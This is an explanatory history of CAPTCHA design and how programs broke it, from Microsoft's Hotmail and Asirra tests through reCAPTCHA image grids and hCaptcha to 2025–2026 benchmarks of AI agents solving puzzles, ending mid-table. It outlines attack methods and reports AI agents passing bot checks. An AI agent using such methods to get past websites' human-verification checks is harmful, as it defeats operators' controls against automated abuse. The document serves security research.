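In a follow-up experiment, Microsoft researchers Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues compared people with neural networks on isolated characters (*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, 2005). The networks did as well as people or better under every kind of distortion and clutter then in common use, and recognised at least 95 percent of characters even in the hardest conditions. Character recognition could therefore no longer be used to distinguish people from programs.

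The test's security therefore depended entirely on how hard it was to segment the characters. A program that recognises 95 percent of isolated characters gets all eight right in 66 percent of challenges. To keep that program's pass rate down to Microsoft's limit of one in 10,000, the arcs would have to prevent correct segmentation in all but about one of every 6,600 challenges. The designers nevertheless described the Hotmail test as "extremely difficult and expensive for computers to solve", again without saying how long it would stay that way.

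### How the Hotmail test failed

Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad, of Newcastle University in England, broke the Hotmail test in the summer of 2007. They told Microsoft in September and, at the company's request, kept the work confidential until 10 April 2008. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2008) describes how they developed their program on 100 pictures and then tried it on 500 new ones. The program correctly split 92 percent of the new pictures into separate characters, taking less than a tenth of a second for each on a desktop computer.

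Their program used no sophisticated AI. It turned the picture black and white, cut it wherever a column contained no ink, and grouped touching pixels into separate shapes. Telling arcs from characters was easy because arcs tended to have fewer pixels and to lie near the edge of the picture, and they never enclosed a space as an A or an 8 does. Since every challenge had eight characters, the program could identify which of the remaining shapes held two or three characters stuck together, and it cut those into equal parts.

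Yan and El Ahmad estimated the success rate of the full attack without building its second half, character recognition. They used the 95 percent recognition rate that Microsoft's researchers had published, which gave a pass rate of about 61 percent (0.92 × 0.95⁸). This is probably an underestimate, since the characters in their samples were less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiment. Spammers may have automated the attack earlier. In February 2008, a security firm analysed a bot that was opening accounts on Microsoft's email service with a success rate of 30 to 35 percent. The bot sent each picture to a remote server, and outsiders could not tell whether a program or a paid worker was answering.

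The assumption that segmentation is hard in general was still sound. Hotmail's test failed because it posed a much easier version of the problem, partly to stay readable. People would also have struggled if the thick arcs had crossed the letters, so the designers kept them apart, and the gap let the program separate them. Microsoft's researchers had checked the test against the segmentation attacks they knew about, and it had withstood them.

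This was a poor outcome for the win-win argument. Hotmail lost its protection, and AI research gained only a way to remove arcs from Hotmail's pictures. An attack that the same two researchers had published in 2007 contributed even less to AI. It broke several schemes almost completely by counting the dark pixels in each character, because the distortions had not changed the counts enough to hide which letter was which.

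A variant of the Hotmail attack worked on a test that Yahoo used until March 2008, with an estimated pass rate of about 60 percent. Yahoo's replacement packed the characters more tightly, and Yan and El Ahmad estimated that their attack passed it about 26 percent of the time. Google had relied on this crowding from the start, and Yan and El Ahmad's program segmented only 12 percent of Google's challenges. They concluded that crowding was the most promising defence left, and doubted that any single segmentation attack would ever work on all text CAPTCHAs, because there were hundreds of designs.

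Crowding also made the text harder for people to read, because "rn" can look like "m" and "cl" like "d" when letters touch. Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6 percent of Google's challenges and about 10 percent of Yahoo's new ones. For a designer who wanted nine in ten people to pass, these ambiguities alone would account for most of the permitted failures.

### reCAPTCHA and words that OCR had failed to read

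In 2007, von Ahn and his colleagues launched reCAPTCHA, which took its words from scanned books and newspapers. A visitor saw two words. The system already had the answer to one of them and used it to decide whether the visitor passed. OCR software had failed to read the other, and visitors' answers helped to digitise the text it came from. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009.

This gave the hardness assumption a new kind of support. Earlier designers had distorted words and hoped that programs would fail to read them, whereas reCAPTCHA started with words that programs had already failed to read. But those were ordinary OCR programs of the time, and nobody had trained them to pass reCAPTCHA, so their failures were weak evidence of what a program built for the purpose could do. The same weakness had undermined the case for pessimal print.

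At first the evidence was mixed. reCAPTCHA outlasted the blogger's program of December 2009 by changing its pictures. In 2011, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell broke many other text schemes but failed on reCAPTCHA. A year later, another team passed 40 percent of the challenges in reCAPTCHA's 2011 version, using a long sequence of image-processing steps written specifically for it. This still fit the familiar pattern, in which an attacker finds a weakness in one version and the operator replaces it.

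### The Street View network

Google's own researchers broke the pattern in December 2013 while working on a different problem. Google wanted to read house numbers in photographs from its Street View cars so that it could place buildings on its maps. Older systems first found the number, then split it into digits, then identified each digit. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained one network to do all three steps at once.

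The network takes in the whole picture, X. It produces a probability for each possible length of the number, L, and a probability for each possible digit at each position, S₁, S₂ and so on. The probability of a whole sequence s of n digits is then

P(S = s | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X).

The program outputs the most probable sequence of digits without finding where one digit ends and the next begins. It therefore has no separate segmentation step that can fail. Designers of text CAPTCHAs had relied for a decade on programs failing at that step.

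On a public set of about 200,000 house numbers, the network got 96 percent of complete numbers right. Goodfellow and colleagues put human accuracy at about 98 percent, which the network matched when they excluded the roughly 4 percent of pictures on which its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose as they added layers, and the best version had eleven. They then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles, which by that time consisted of artificially distorted text, and it transcribed 99.8 percent of them correctly.

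The 99.8 percent result settled the question that von Ahn's ten-year forecast of 2012 had left open. Less than two years after that forecast, a program scored higher on the system's hardest puzzles than the 92 percent he had given for people. The two figures come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in difficulty should have favoured the people.

Goodfellow and colleagues credit the recent successes of such networks to more computing power, larger training sets and better training methods. Google had tens of millions of labelled house numbers, and it trained the network for the public data set for about six days, using ten linked copies of it. None of these causes would have appeared in a history of commercial OCR, so a forecaster extrapolating from that history would have had no warning.

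In this case, the general problem had been solved well enough to be useful. By the time the paper appeared, the system had already helped to read close to 100 million street numbers. But this happened in the opposite order from the one the win-win argument had envisaged. Google's researchers set out to solve a useful problem, and finally tested their solution on reCAPTCHA to see how widely it applied.

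Their network for house numbers could read at most five digits, and they described reading arbitrary text in photographs as still highly challenging. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks that learned to read several styles of CAPTCHA from computer-generated examples. Each network was fast and very accurate on its own style, but brittle when the pictures differed from those in its training. Generating more realistic training pictures made the networks less brittle. A near-perfect pass rate on one CAPTCHA could therefore reflect a narrow skill, although by this point an attacker could acquire a new skill by retraining a network instead of studying each test and writing new rules by hand.

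### One solver for many tests

In 2014, Elie Bursztein's team, from Google and Stanford University, took a different approach to building a general solver. Their solver finds every plausible place to cut a string of letters, producing many overlapping pieces. It scores each piece by comparing it with labelled examples. It then weighs the possible sequences of pieces from the left edge of the picture to the right, and chooses the answer by a vote among them. Because it scores the cuts by how readable the resulting pieces are, it does segmentation and recognition together.

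Chellapilla and Simard had proposed much the same idea in 2004, in a section on how to build an automatic segmenter, but reported no results. Bursztein and colleagues knew of nobody who had made it work since. One obstacle was the number of possible combinations of cuts. An early version of their solver could take nine hours on a 12-letter challenge. After they pruned the unlikely cuts, it averaged about six seconds on a laptop.

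They tested the solver on eight schemes, giving it labelled examples of each but making no other adjustments. For six of the schemes, they could compare it with the best earlier attack, which in most cases had been tuned by hand.

| Scheme | Single-step solver | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2011 version | 38.7% | 5% |
| Baidu, 2013 version | 55.2% | 51% |
| CNN | 51.1% | 16% |
| eBay | 51.4% | 43% |
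| Wikipedia | 28.3% | 25% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 version | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 version | 22.3% | None given |
| Yahoo | 5.3% | None given |

Bursztein and colleagues give the pass rate on reCAPTCHA as 33.34 percent in their abstract, but their results section lists 22.67 percent for the 2011 version and 22.34 percent for the 2013 version. The figures in the results section are safer to use because the paper breaks them down by method.

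The general solver did better than earlier attacks on five schemes and worse on one, the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA. The specialised attack that beat it on reCAPTCHA could not solve CNN's scheme at all. This largely answers the doubt that Yan and El Ahmad had expressed six years earlier, because a single method could now get past every widely used scheme the team tried, including the crowded letters that had looked like the best remaining defence. Operators could no longer count on a new design to make attackers start over. When Baidu switched to hollow letters in 2013, for example, the solver's pass rate went up.

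Bursztein and colleagues overstated their results when they argued that their work brought about the very good OCR that the win-win argument had promised if the tests were broken. A program that misreads 19 out of 20 Yahoo challenges is accurate enough for a spammer but not for a library. Their claim better fits the neural networks they also tried. The gains on some reCAPTCHA pictures were so large that the team suspected the networks had a substantial advantage over people.

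### The Vicarious claim and its critics

Two months before the Street View paper, the California start-up Vicarious (2013) said that its software passed up to 90 percent of text CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others, and that such tests were "no longer effective as a Turing test". The company had modelled the software, called a Recursive Cortical Network, on the human visual system. It said the software needed little data or computing power.

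Vicarious released a video but no paper. Its founders said that publishing was constraining and might help spammers. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* collected reactions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that other groups had published impressive results on shared benchmarks, which let anyone compare them. Nils Nilsson, a historian of AI who had taught one of the founders, thought Vicarious's work was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. Gizmodo reported critics' complaints that the software failed on checkerboard backgrounds and non-Roman alphabets.

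Von Ahn counted Vicarious's claim as the 51st of its kind to reach him in a decade. He told Newsday that such stories had come out every six months since 2003. His scepticism was reasonable, since most earlier claims had concerned a single version of a single test, and the tests had remained in use. But that record also made it easy to overlook the claim that mattered. By the end of the year, Google's researchers had published a higher pass rate than Vicarious had claimed and explained how they got it.

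In 2017, *Science* published the company's own paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, which describes a model that handles recognition, segmentation and reasoning about hidden parts in a single process. The Vicarious team reports that the model outperformed deep neural networks on a benchmark of text in natural scenes while using 300 times less training data. Dileep George, one of the founders, explained in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) that a standard network trained on hundreds of thousands of As and Bs may still fail on an A that overlaps a B, unless its training included that case. People can cope without such training, and his team wanted a program that could too.

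This attack came closest of all to what the inventors of CAPTCHAs had hoped for. The researchers used the test as a challenge problem, tried to solve it in a general way, and published a method that learns from few examples. In 2013 George had claimed much more, calling CAPTCHAs a stepping stone to a general algorithm for vision and saying that an algorithm that solved vision in general would be a general AI system. The published results concern reading text, which is a small part of vision. Von Ahn replied to the original announcement, in Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, that passing a CAPTCHA "does not imply the thing thinks like a human", and his point still applies.

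### The end of distorted words

Google had already begun to rely less on the words. The Independent's *US startup claims to have solved CAPTCHAs in a breakthrough for AI* reported that in October 2013 the company switched reCAPTCHA from text to numbers, which people find easier to read. It also began to consider how visitors behaved before, during and after the test. Google announced the changes at almost the same time as Vicarious made its announcement, though nobody outside Google could say whether the two were connected.

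This change helps explain why the test stayed in use so long after programs could pass it better than people. Google could treat the puzzle as one piece of evidence among several, so it might still identify a bot from its behaviour even if the bot read the numbers correctly. Websites that had installed the old version also had little reason to switch quickly, since paid workers had been able to get past it for years. Google withdrew the distorted-word test at the end of March 2018, more than four years after its own network had transcribed 99.8 percent of the hardest puzzles.

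## Photographs: forecasts and breaks, 2007 to 2024

Years before Google withdrew its distorted words, other designers looked for a task at which people outperformed programs by a wider margin. Many chose to ask what a photograph showed. One such test, Microsoft's Asirra of 2007, came with the clearest numerical forecast in the history of CAPTCHAs, because its designers relied on a percentage from computer vision experts.

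### Twelve photographs of pets

Asirra (Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access) showed visitors 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported that people passed 99.6 percent of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

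A server can make a picture of distorted text from the answer, but in 2007 no program could make a convincing photograph of a cat, so Microsoft needed a large stock of labelled photographs. Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals, provided three million that volunteers at animal shelters had labelled. In exchange, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each one. The collection grew by nearly 10,000 photographs a day. Microsoft had to keep the labels secret, because an attacker who had them could look up the answers without using machine vision.

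In a patent application of September 2007, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009), the designers argued that general machine vision was a much harder problem than reading text. A photographic test could therefore be easy for people and still keep programs out, whereas every extra distortion of a word also meant losing some human visitors. John Douceur had made a stronger claim that June in The New York Times' *A Dog or a Cat?* (2007), saying, "For software, this is wildly hard." The animals appeared at different angles and in different positions, with varied backgrounds and lighting. The designers were more cautious in the patent application, where they predicted that programs would get better at such pictures as machine vision improved, but not how quickly.

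### The experts' 60 percent

The percentage came from an informal poll. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs* includes an account of it from the web page of a later contest. Computer vision experts said it would be difficult to build a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that exceeded 60 percent accuracy on these photographs without a major advance in the state of the art. The account omits how many experts took part and exactly what they were asked.

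A program that tosses a coin for each photograph gets all 12 right once in 4,096 challenges. At 60 percent accuracy, the chance is 0.6¹², or about one in 459. The one in 54,000 given in the abstract can't be the chance of passing a single challenge, because even tossing a coin gives better odds.

The likely explanation is a rule that Microsoft proposed to add, called a token bucket. The site keeps a count of tokens for each visitor. Each answer uses one up, and each correct answer earns some back, five in the patent application's example. Once visitors run out, they have to answer correctly twice within about five attempts before the site lets them in. A program that passes one challenge with probability *p* then succeeds on roughly 5*p*² of its attempts, because a correct answer helps only if another soon follows. That is one in 3.4 million for the coin-tosser, which matches the application's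 figure, and about one in 42,000 for a classifier with 60 percent accuracy, or one in 53,000 if the second correct answer has to come within four attempts. So the abstract's figure appears to combine the experts' 60 percent, which is the only part that forecasts anything about AI, with a rule of this kind.

If the experts' estimate was too low by more than a few percentage points, Asirra would need the token bucket from the first day. Hossen and Hei (2021), in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, note that Asirra's designers would tolerate a pass rate of up to 0.6 percent for programs. Without the token bucket, a classifier reaches that rate when it gets 65 percent of photographs right. At 68 percent accuracy it reaches 1 percent, the rate at which many researchers call a test broken.

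### How Golle beat the forecast

Asirra, Microsoft's CAPTCHA, asked users to tell cats from dogs in 12 photographs. The Spokesman-Review described it on 26 March 2007, and Microsoft's researchers presented it at a security conference that October. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008), submitted to a preprint archive on 24 March 2008, reported a classifier that told Asirra's cats from its dogs with 82.7 percent accuracy, more than 20 points above the experts' forecast of 60 percent. The classifier, built by Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center, could pass a full challenge 10.3 percent of the time, about 47 times as often as one with 60 percent accuracy.

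Golle used support-vector machines, which were already a standard tool. A support-vector machine takes examples from two groups, each described by a list of numbers, and finds the boundary that best separates the groups. It then classifies a new example by which side of the boundary it falls on. Golle's numbers described the colours and textures in each photograph. A program can measure both without finding the animal or working out its pose, so most of the difficulties Douceur had listed mattered less than he expected. The program only needed to find a fairly weak statistical difference between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs.

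The attack also needed labelled examples. Yu and Yan write in *Security Design in Human Computation Games* that Golle had to label 13,000 photographs by hand because Microsoft kept Petfinder's labels secret, and they call such work tedious and expensive. But if people can sort 12 photographs in 30 seconds, as Elson and colleagues found, then 13,000 take about nine hours. The forecast was supposed to hold until a major advance in machine vision, but well-known methods and a day or two of labelling were enough to prove it wrong.

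The experts' mistake was therefore more about what the methods of 2007 could already do, given enough examples, than about future progress. Nobody seems to have made a serious attempt before the poll, so the experts had to rely on their general sense of the field. That sense probably came from harder problems, such as finding an animal in a cluttered scene or naming one object out of hundreds.

A test in active use can also mislead people about what programs can do. Yu and Yan wrote in 2009, citing Golle's attack, that nobody could automate the labelling because computer vision did not work well on cats and dogs, "otherwise the CAPTCHA would have no reason to exist at all". A program had already labelled 83 percent of the photographs correctly a year earlier. They had reason to say that this was too inaccurate for labelling a database, but the existence of the test was not evidence for that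 claim.

### Whether safeguards could rescue the test

Golle wrote in the preprint that Microsoft could still deploy Asirra securely with appropriate safeguards, and that it offered an appealing balance between usability and security. In a later version of the abstract, he recommended the token bucket but advised against another of Microsoft's proposals, which gave visitors partial credit for nearly correct answers.

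Partial credit was dangerous because it helped programs much more than people. A program with 82.7 percent accuracy gets all 12 photographs right about 10 percent of the time and makes exactly one mistake another 26 percent of the time, so leniency could more than triple its chances. People hardly ever make a mistake, so they gain almost nothing.

The token bucket still helps against Golle's program, but less, because its effect depends on squaring the pass rate, which was no longer small. Against a 60 percent classifier, the rule with five refilled tokens cuts the success rate by a factor of about 90. Against Golle's, it cuts the rate from 10 percent to a little over 4 percent. A stricter site could require two correct answers in a row, which would reduce Golle's success rate to about 1.1 percent and still admit 99 percent of people. Golle had roughly this balance in mind, and his position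 was defensible in 2008, but it implied a forecast that classifiers would not get much better than 83 percent.

### From 83 to 99 percent

They had by 2012, when Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues reported in *Cats and Dogs* that their program reached 92.9 percent on 24,990 photographs Microsoft had released for research. Their method suggests another reason why the original poll went wrong. A leading method for detecting objects scored only 32 out of 100 at finding whole cats and 22 at finding whole dogs, against 54 for bicycles, because an animal's body bends into so many shapes. Anyone who thought of the task as recognising a cat in any position would have been right to call it hard. Parkhi and colleagues' program instead looked for faces, which change shape much less. It modelled a face as one main part joined by springs to eight smaller ones, and compared how well the picture fitted a cat's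 face and a dog's.

They also trained the program on pictures from elsewhere, such as photo-sharing sites and social networks for pet owners, and used Microsoft's photographs only to test it. Keeping Petfinder's labels secret did nothing to stop such an attack. Asirra was still protecting a number of websites at the time, four years after Golle's preprint.

The following year Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited its members to classify Asirra's photographs. BigDATAwire (2013) reported that Golle's result was already enough to make the test obsolete, a harsher verdict than Golle's own. The organisers wanted to see how far newer methods could go, including deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The contest ended in early 2014. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9 percent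 accuracy. He used OverFeat, a neural network library he had written during his doctorate and had already used to win a contest in locating many kinds of objects.

Raising each accuracy to the twelfth power gives an estimate of the pass rate.

| Classifier | Photographs classified correctly | Chance of getting all 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.02% |
| Limit expected by the experts | 60% | 0.2% |
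| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | 92.9% | 41% |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |
| People, according to Elson and colleagues | about 99.97% | 99.6% |

Safeguards of the kind Golle had recommended would have been impractical against Sermanet's 2014 program. To keep the program's success rate below 1 percent, a site would have had to require 35 perfect answers in a row, covering 420 photographs. People were still far more accurate than the program. Their pass rate implies one mistake in about 3,000 photographs, compared with one in about 90 for the program.

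Golle passed the experts' forecast limit of 60 percent by a wide margin six years before the Kaggle result, without deep learning. The experts had made an exception for a major advance, and deep learning was one, but it explains the last step in the table, from 93 to 99 percent, and not how the limit was first passed. The exception fails to excuse the forecast only because Golle's method was so ordinary. "Major advance" has no agreed meaning, so a forecaster can always apply the term afterwards to whatever method succeeded.

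### Image grids

Asirra used the same question every time, so an attacker needed only one classifier. A test with questions about any kind of object would, in principle, be much harder to prepare for. Google's reCAPTCHA version 2, released in 2014, seemed to be such a test. A visitor first ticked a box. If Google was unsure whether the visitor was human, it showed a sample picture, usually with a word such as "wine", and asked the visitor to select similar ones from nine others.

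According to Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis in *I Am Robot*, Google wanted to spare ordinary visitors the effort of solving puzzles and to set programs a harder task than reading text. The task was assumed to be hard because programs could not tell what a picture was about well enough to match it with others. Google gave no date and no figure comparable to the experts' 60 percent.

In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues at Columbia University published the first break of the image grids, about two years after the grids came out. By then several companies and research groups offered software that returned words describing a picture. The attack compared the words this software returned for each picture with those for the sample and chose the best matches. It passed 70.78 percent of 2,235 live challenges, taking 19 seconds on average.

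The 71 percent reflects lenient grading and repeated pictures as well as machine vision. In a trial on 700 stored challenges, the best image-describing service identified the exact set of correct pictures only 40 percent of the time. The rate rose to 61 percent when the researchers allowed for reCAPTCHA's grading, which often accepted answers with a missing or a wrong picture. Adding a program that learned which descriptions matched which requests raised it to 67 percent. The further rise in the live test came at least partly from Google's reuse of pictures. The researchers had labelled 3,000 of them by hand, so their program often recognised repeats.

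Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that Google itself was unsure what some pictures in each grid showed, and that it was using visitors' answers to label them, as it had done with scanned words. Asirra's designers did not have this problem. An operator that doesn't know all the right answers can't insist on a perfect score, so using the test to collect data led to the leniency and made it easier for programs to pass.

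Even so, the attack compared well with paid workers. The researchers sent the same 700 challenges to a solving service that charged $2 per 1,000. Its workers solved only 321 (46 percent), partly because some answers arrived too late. A version of the program that ran entirely on the researchers' own computer passed 42 percent at almost no cost.

The same method passed 83.5 percent of 200 challenges from a test that Facebook was using to stop suspicious links. Facebook showed 12 pictures instead of nine, and usually five to seven were correct. That makes guessing much harder but gives no protection against a program that can recognise the pictures. Facebook also filled its grids with unrelated subjects, whereas Google tended to mix one kind of food with other kinds.

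### How few kinds of object the tests used

Ten kinds of content accounted for more than 91 percent of the grid challenges that Sivakorn and colleagues collected, so the grids' apparent advantage over Asirra, that their questions could be about anything, was largely theoretical.

After they told Google about their findings, Google changed both the pictures and how it assessed visitors. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) found that the newer challenges used busy street scenes, often blurred or noisy, and that image-describing services now did poorly on them. Some pictures may also have included adversarial changes, which people barely notice but which make a program misread an image. But the 10,385 challenges the researchers collected from eight websites in 2019 used only 19 kinds of object, and five of these (buses, traffic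 lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants) made up over three quarters of the total.

Nineteen kinds of object are few enough for a program to learn easily. Hossen and colleagues trained an object detector, a program that marks where each object is in a picture. They used a public collection of labelled photographs for eight of the kinds, and gathered and labelled a few thousand pictures themselves for the others. Their program passed 83.25 percent of the challenges, taking about 20 seconds on each. It did better than the 2016 attack ever had, even though Google's improvements had defeated that attack.

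hCaptcha, a rival service, offered even less variety. Its makers presented it as a drop-in replacement for reCAPTCHA that paid websites for their visitors' answers. The money came from companies that wanted people to label pictures for training AI systems, so the service was helping to build the capability that its own test assumed programs lacked. In April 2020 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a great many websites, switched to hCaptcha because of the cost of reCAPTCHA and concerns about privacy.

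Hossen and Hei collected 5,000 hCaptcha challenges between May and July of that year and found only nine kinds of object, all of which were in another public collection of labelled pictures. They retrained a small, widely available neural network on 45,000 of those pictures in under two and a half hours. Running on a modest computer without a graphics processor, the network passed 259 of 270 live challenges (95.93 percent).

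The network was less accurate than this pass rate suggests. On pictures it had not been trained on, it chose the right label out of nine about 88 percent of the time. If hCaptcha had required nine correct answers, as Asirra required 12, a program with that accuracy would have passed about 32 percent of challenges. With one mistake allowed, it would have passed about 70 percent. hCaptcha often allowed a mistake, and its task was also easier, since deciding whether a picture shows a bus is simpler than choosing among nine labels. A mediocre classifier could therefore pass nearly every challenge, whereas on Asirra 83 percent accuracy gave a pass rate of only 10 percent.

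### People against programs

In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues compared people with programs across the main types of CAPTCHA then in use. They inspected popular websites to find out which tests people encountered, then had 1,400 participants solve ten each. Some participants were asked only to solve the tests, while others encountered them while creating an account. According to Ferrell (2026), participants took about 4 seconds to tick a box, 9 to 15 for distorted text, 15 to 32 for image grids and 18 to 42 for tests built as small games.

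People were right 50 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the test, and programs 85 to 100 percent. Newspapers widely reported that bots now beat people at CAPTCHAs. But Searles and colleagues took the figures for programs from earlier papers and ran no bots themselves. Each of those papers describes an attack on a particular version of a test, sometimes made years before the participants were tested. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work. The comparison shows that someone had once built a program that did better than these participants on each type of test, but not that an ordinary bot of 2023 would have done so on the same challenges.

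The two image-grid attacks published in 2021 took 19 and 20 seconds per challenge, which is within the range for people. Operating the browser took up much of that time. Hossen and Hei's network classified the pictures in less than four seconds.

### Solving the picture and passing the test

Visitors normally needed only a correct answer to pass Asirra or EZ-Gimpy, so a program's pass rate measured how well it could see or read. In 2013 Google began to take visitors' behaviour into account as well, which made the pass rate a less direct measure of that ability. With reCAPTCHA version 2, it examined the visitor's browser and the cookies (small identifying files) that its other services had left there to decide how hard a challenge to set, or whether to set one at all.

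Operators had good reasons to do this. Once programs could recognise the pictures, making them harder mostly inconvenienced people. Paid workers could solve any picture that ordinary visitors could, so only information about the visitor, such as how many challenges the same browser had already answered, could distinguish them. Sivakorn and colleagues noticed that Google still gave its hardest distorted text to suspicious visitors in 2016, although programs could already read it. They inferred that Google was using it to slow down paid workers.

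A visitor could now pass without solving anything. By exploiting flaws in Google's assessment of visitors, Sivakorn and colleagues got their program through the tick-box between 52,000 and 60,000 times a day from a single internet address. Conversely, a program that recognised every object might still face more grids, or harder ones, because something about its browser looked suspicious. The 83 percent success rate that Hossen and colleagues achieved in 2021 therefore depended on getting past Google's checks for automated browsers as well as on the quality of their object detector.

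hCaptcha shows what happened to a grid without much behind it. Hossen and Hei found that their pass rate stayed above 90 percent whether they connected from a university, through a commercial privacy service or over Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. It also stayed there when they left obvious signs of automation in place. To make sure that hCaptcha wasn't quietly flagging them, they put the test on a website of their own and tried to register 400 fake accounts. They succeeded 369 times, and 354 times after raising the difficulty setting. Since hCaptcha at that time relied almost entirely on the pictures, a program that could recognise nine kinds of object was enough to defeat it.

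In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer, of ETH Zurich, reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program passed Google's test 100 percent of the time. It used a newer detector from the same family as the one Hossen and colleagues had used. reCAPTCHA can show several grids before it lets a visitor through, so the program may have got some wrong. The pass rate is therefore less informative than the comparison with people, who had to solve about as many grids as the program did. The researchers also found evidence that Google's decision depended heavily on cookies and browsing history, so a person with a newly installed browser could have more trouble passing than a program with a convincing history.

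## Puzzles against general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2026

The program that Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used against Google's grids in 2024 recognised 13 kinds of object, according to Salman and Bicakci. It would have failed on a grid where the task was to find boats or tractors, because nobody had trained it on those. Most earlier attacks had a similar limitation, so an operator could delay attackers by changing the pictures or the question.

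Vision-language models removed much of that protection. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, and its successors can read the instruction on the page and attempt puzzles they weren't specifically prepared for. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes an early step towards this ability, CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP scores how well a picture matches any phrase, so a program can look for tractors without any labelled pictures of them. The attack on reCAPTCHA in *Robot Visions* uses only small, free models on the attacker's own computer, and was meant to show that an attacker doesn't need access to a leading commercial model.

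Salman and Bicakci also describe Halligan, a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It passed 60.7 percent of challenges across 26 families of CAPTCHA without training on any of them, whereas Bursztein's 2014 solver needed labelled examples of each scheme.

### What the newer puzzles assume

CAPTCHA companies responded with puzzles that depend less on naming what a picture shows. A visitor might have to slide a jigsaw piece into its gap, turn an object to match another, click icons in a given order or add up the dots on some dice. The designers of these puzzles assume that software will struggle partly with seeing what is shown and partly with carrying out the required actions.

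Vision-language models have struggled with CAPTCHAs, at least without carefully designed prompts. Salman and Bicakci think the main reason is that a model can name everything in a picture and still fail to identify exactly where each thing is or which way it faces.

Errors also add up over several steps, as they do over the characters of a distorted word. Suppose a puzzle takes three steps and a model gets each one right 74 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes about 40 percent of puzzles. To pass 90 percent, it has to get each step right about 97 percent of the time.

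The solver also has to act on its answer. An agent, an AI model that takes a series of actions such as clicking and typing in a browser, works from screenshots. After working out where a puzzle piece goes, it has to drag the piece the right distance. On some sites the drag also has to look human, because the operator checks both the answer and how the visitor reached it.

Finally, challenges expire. In 1998, AltaVista gave visitors five minutes to answer. Time limits hardly matter to a program that reads a picture in a fraction of a second, but a general model may write pages of reasoning before it clicks. Halligan took a median of 21.8 seconds per challenge, and Oedipus, another solver built on general models, took more than 100.

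### Three evaluations

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) was the first of three large tests of general models. It has 225 puzzles of 20 types, with pictures drawn by human designers or generated by GPT-4o. The researchers chose the puzzles partly for difficulty, leaving out distorted text and simple picture-sorting because basic programs could already solve them. People solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles. The researchers also tested nine models, each connected to software that let it operate a browser. The best, OpenAI's o3, solved 40 percent. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25 percent, and o1, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 5 percent.

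These percentages are imprecise because each agent attempted each type of puzzle only once. A score of 40 percent means eight passes out of 20, so o3's true rate could plausibly be from 22 to 61 percent. (GPT-4o's score of 5.7 percent is impossible with 20 attempts, so at least one run must have differed from this setup.) One attempt per type is also too few to tell whether o3 would pass every type 40 percent of the time or pass eight types every time and the other twelve never. The difference matters because a website usually uses one type. In the first case, an attacker would need two or three attempts on average, but in the second, twelve of the 20 types would keep the attacker out completely.

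Cost was another obstacle. Luo and colleagues list a cost of $66.40 for o3. Even if that covered all 225 puzzles, each one cost about 30 cents, roughly 100 times 2Captcha's highest advertised price for a reCAPTCHA answer.

In May 2026, *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection, CaptchaBench. A program generates puzzles of eight types, and each model attempts 200 of each type. Fifty volunteers tried to tell the generated pictures from screenshots of real CAPTCHAs and were right 51 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Six general-purpose models passed between 33.6 and 47.4 percent of the puzzles, and Halligan passed 54.7 percent.

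The researchers then trained their own solver, CaptchaMind, from an open model with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It solved 82.9 percent of the CaptchaBench puzzles and 71.0 percent of a set of real ones. They trained it on 16,000 generated puzzles, with no human labelling. Anyone who can imitate a CAPTCHA's generator can produce as many labelled examples as they need.

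The third evaluation, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight models as agents on ten types of puzzle in simulated web pages.

| Evaluation | Date | Puzzle types | Highest score of a general model | Lowest score of a general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld (Luo and colleagues) | May 2025 | 20 | o3, 40.0% | o1, 5.0% |
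| CaptchaBench (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | May 2026 | 8 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 47.4% | GPT-5, 33.6% |
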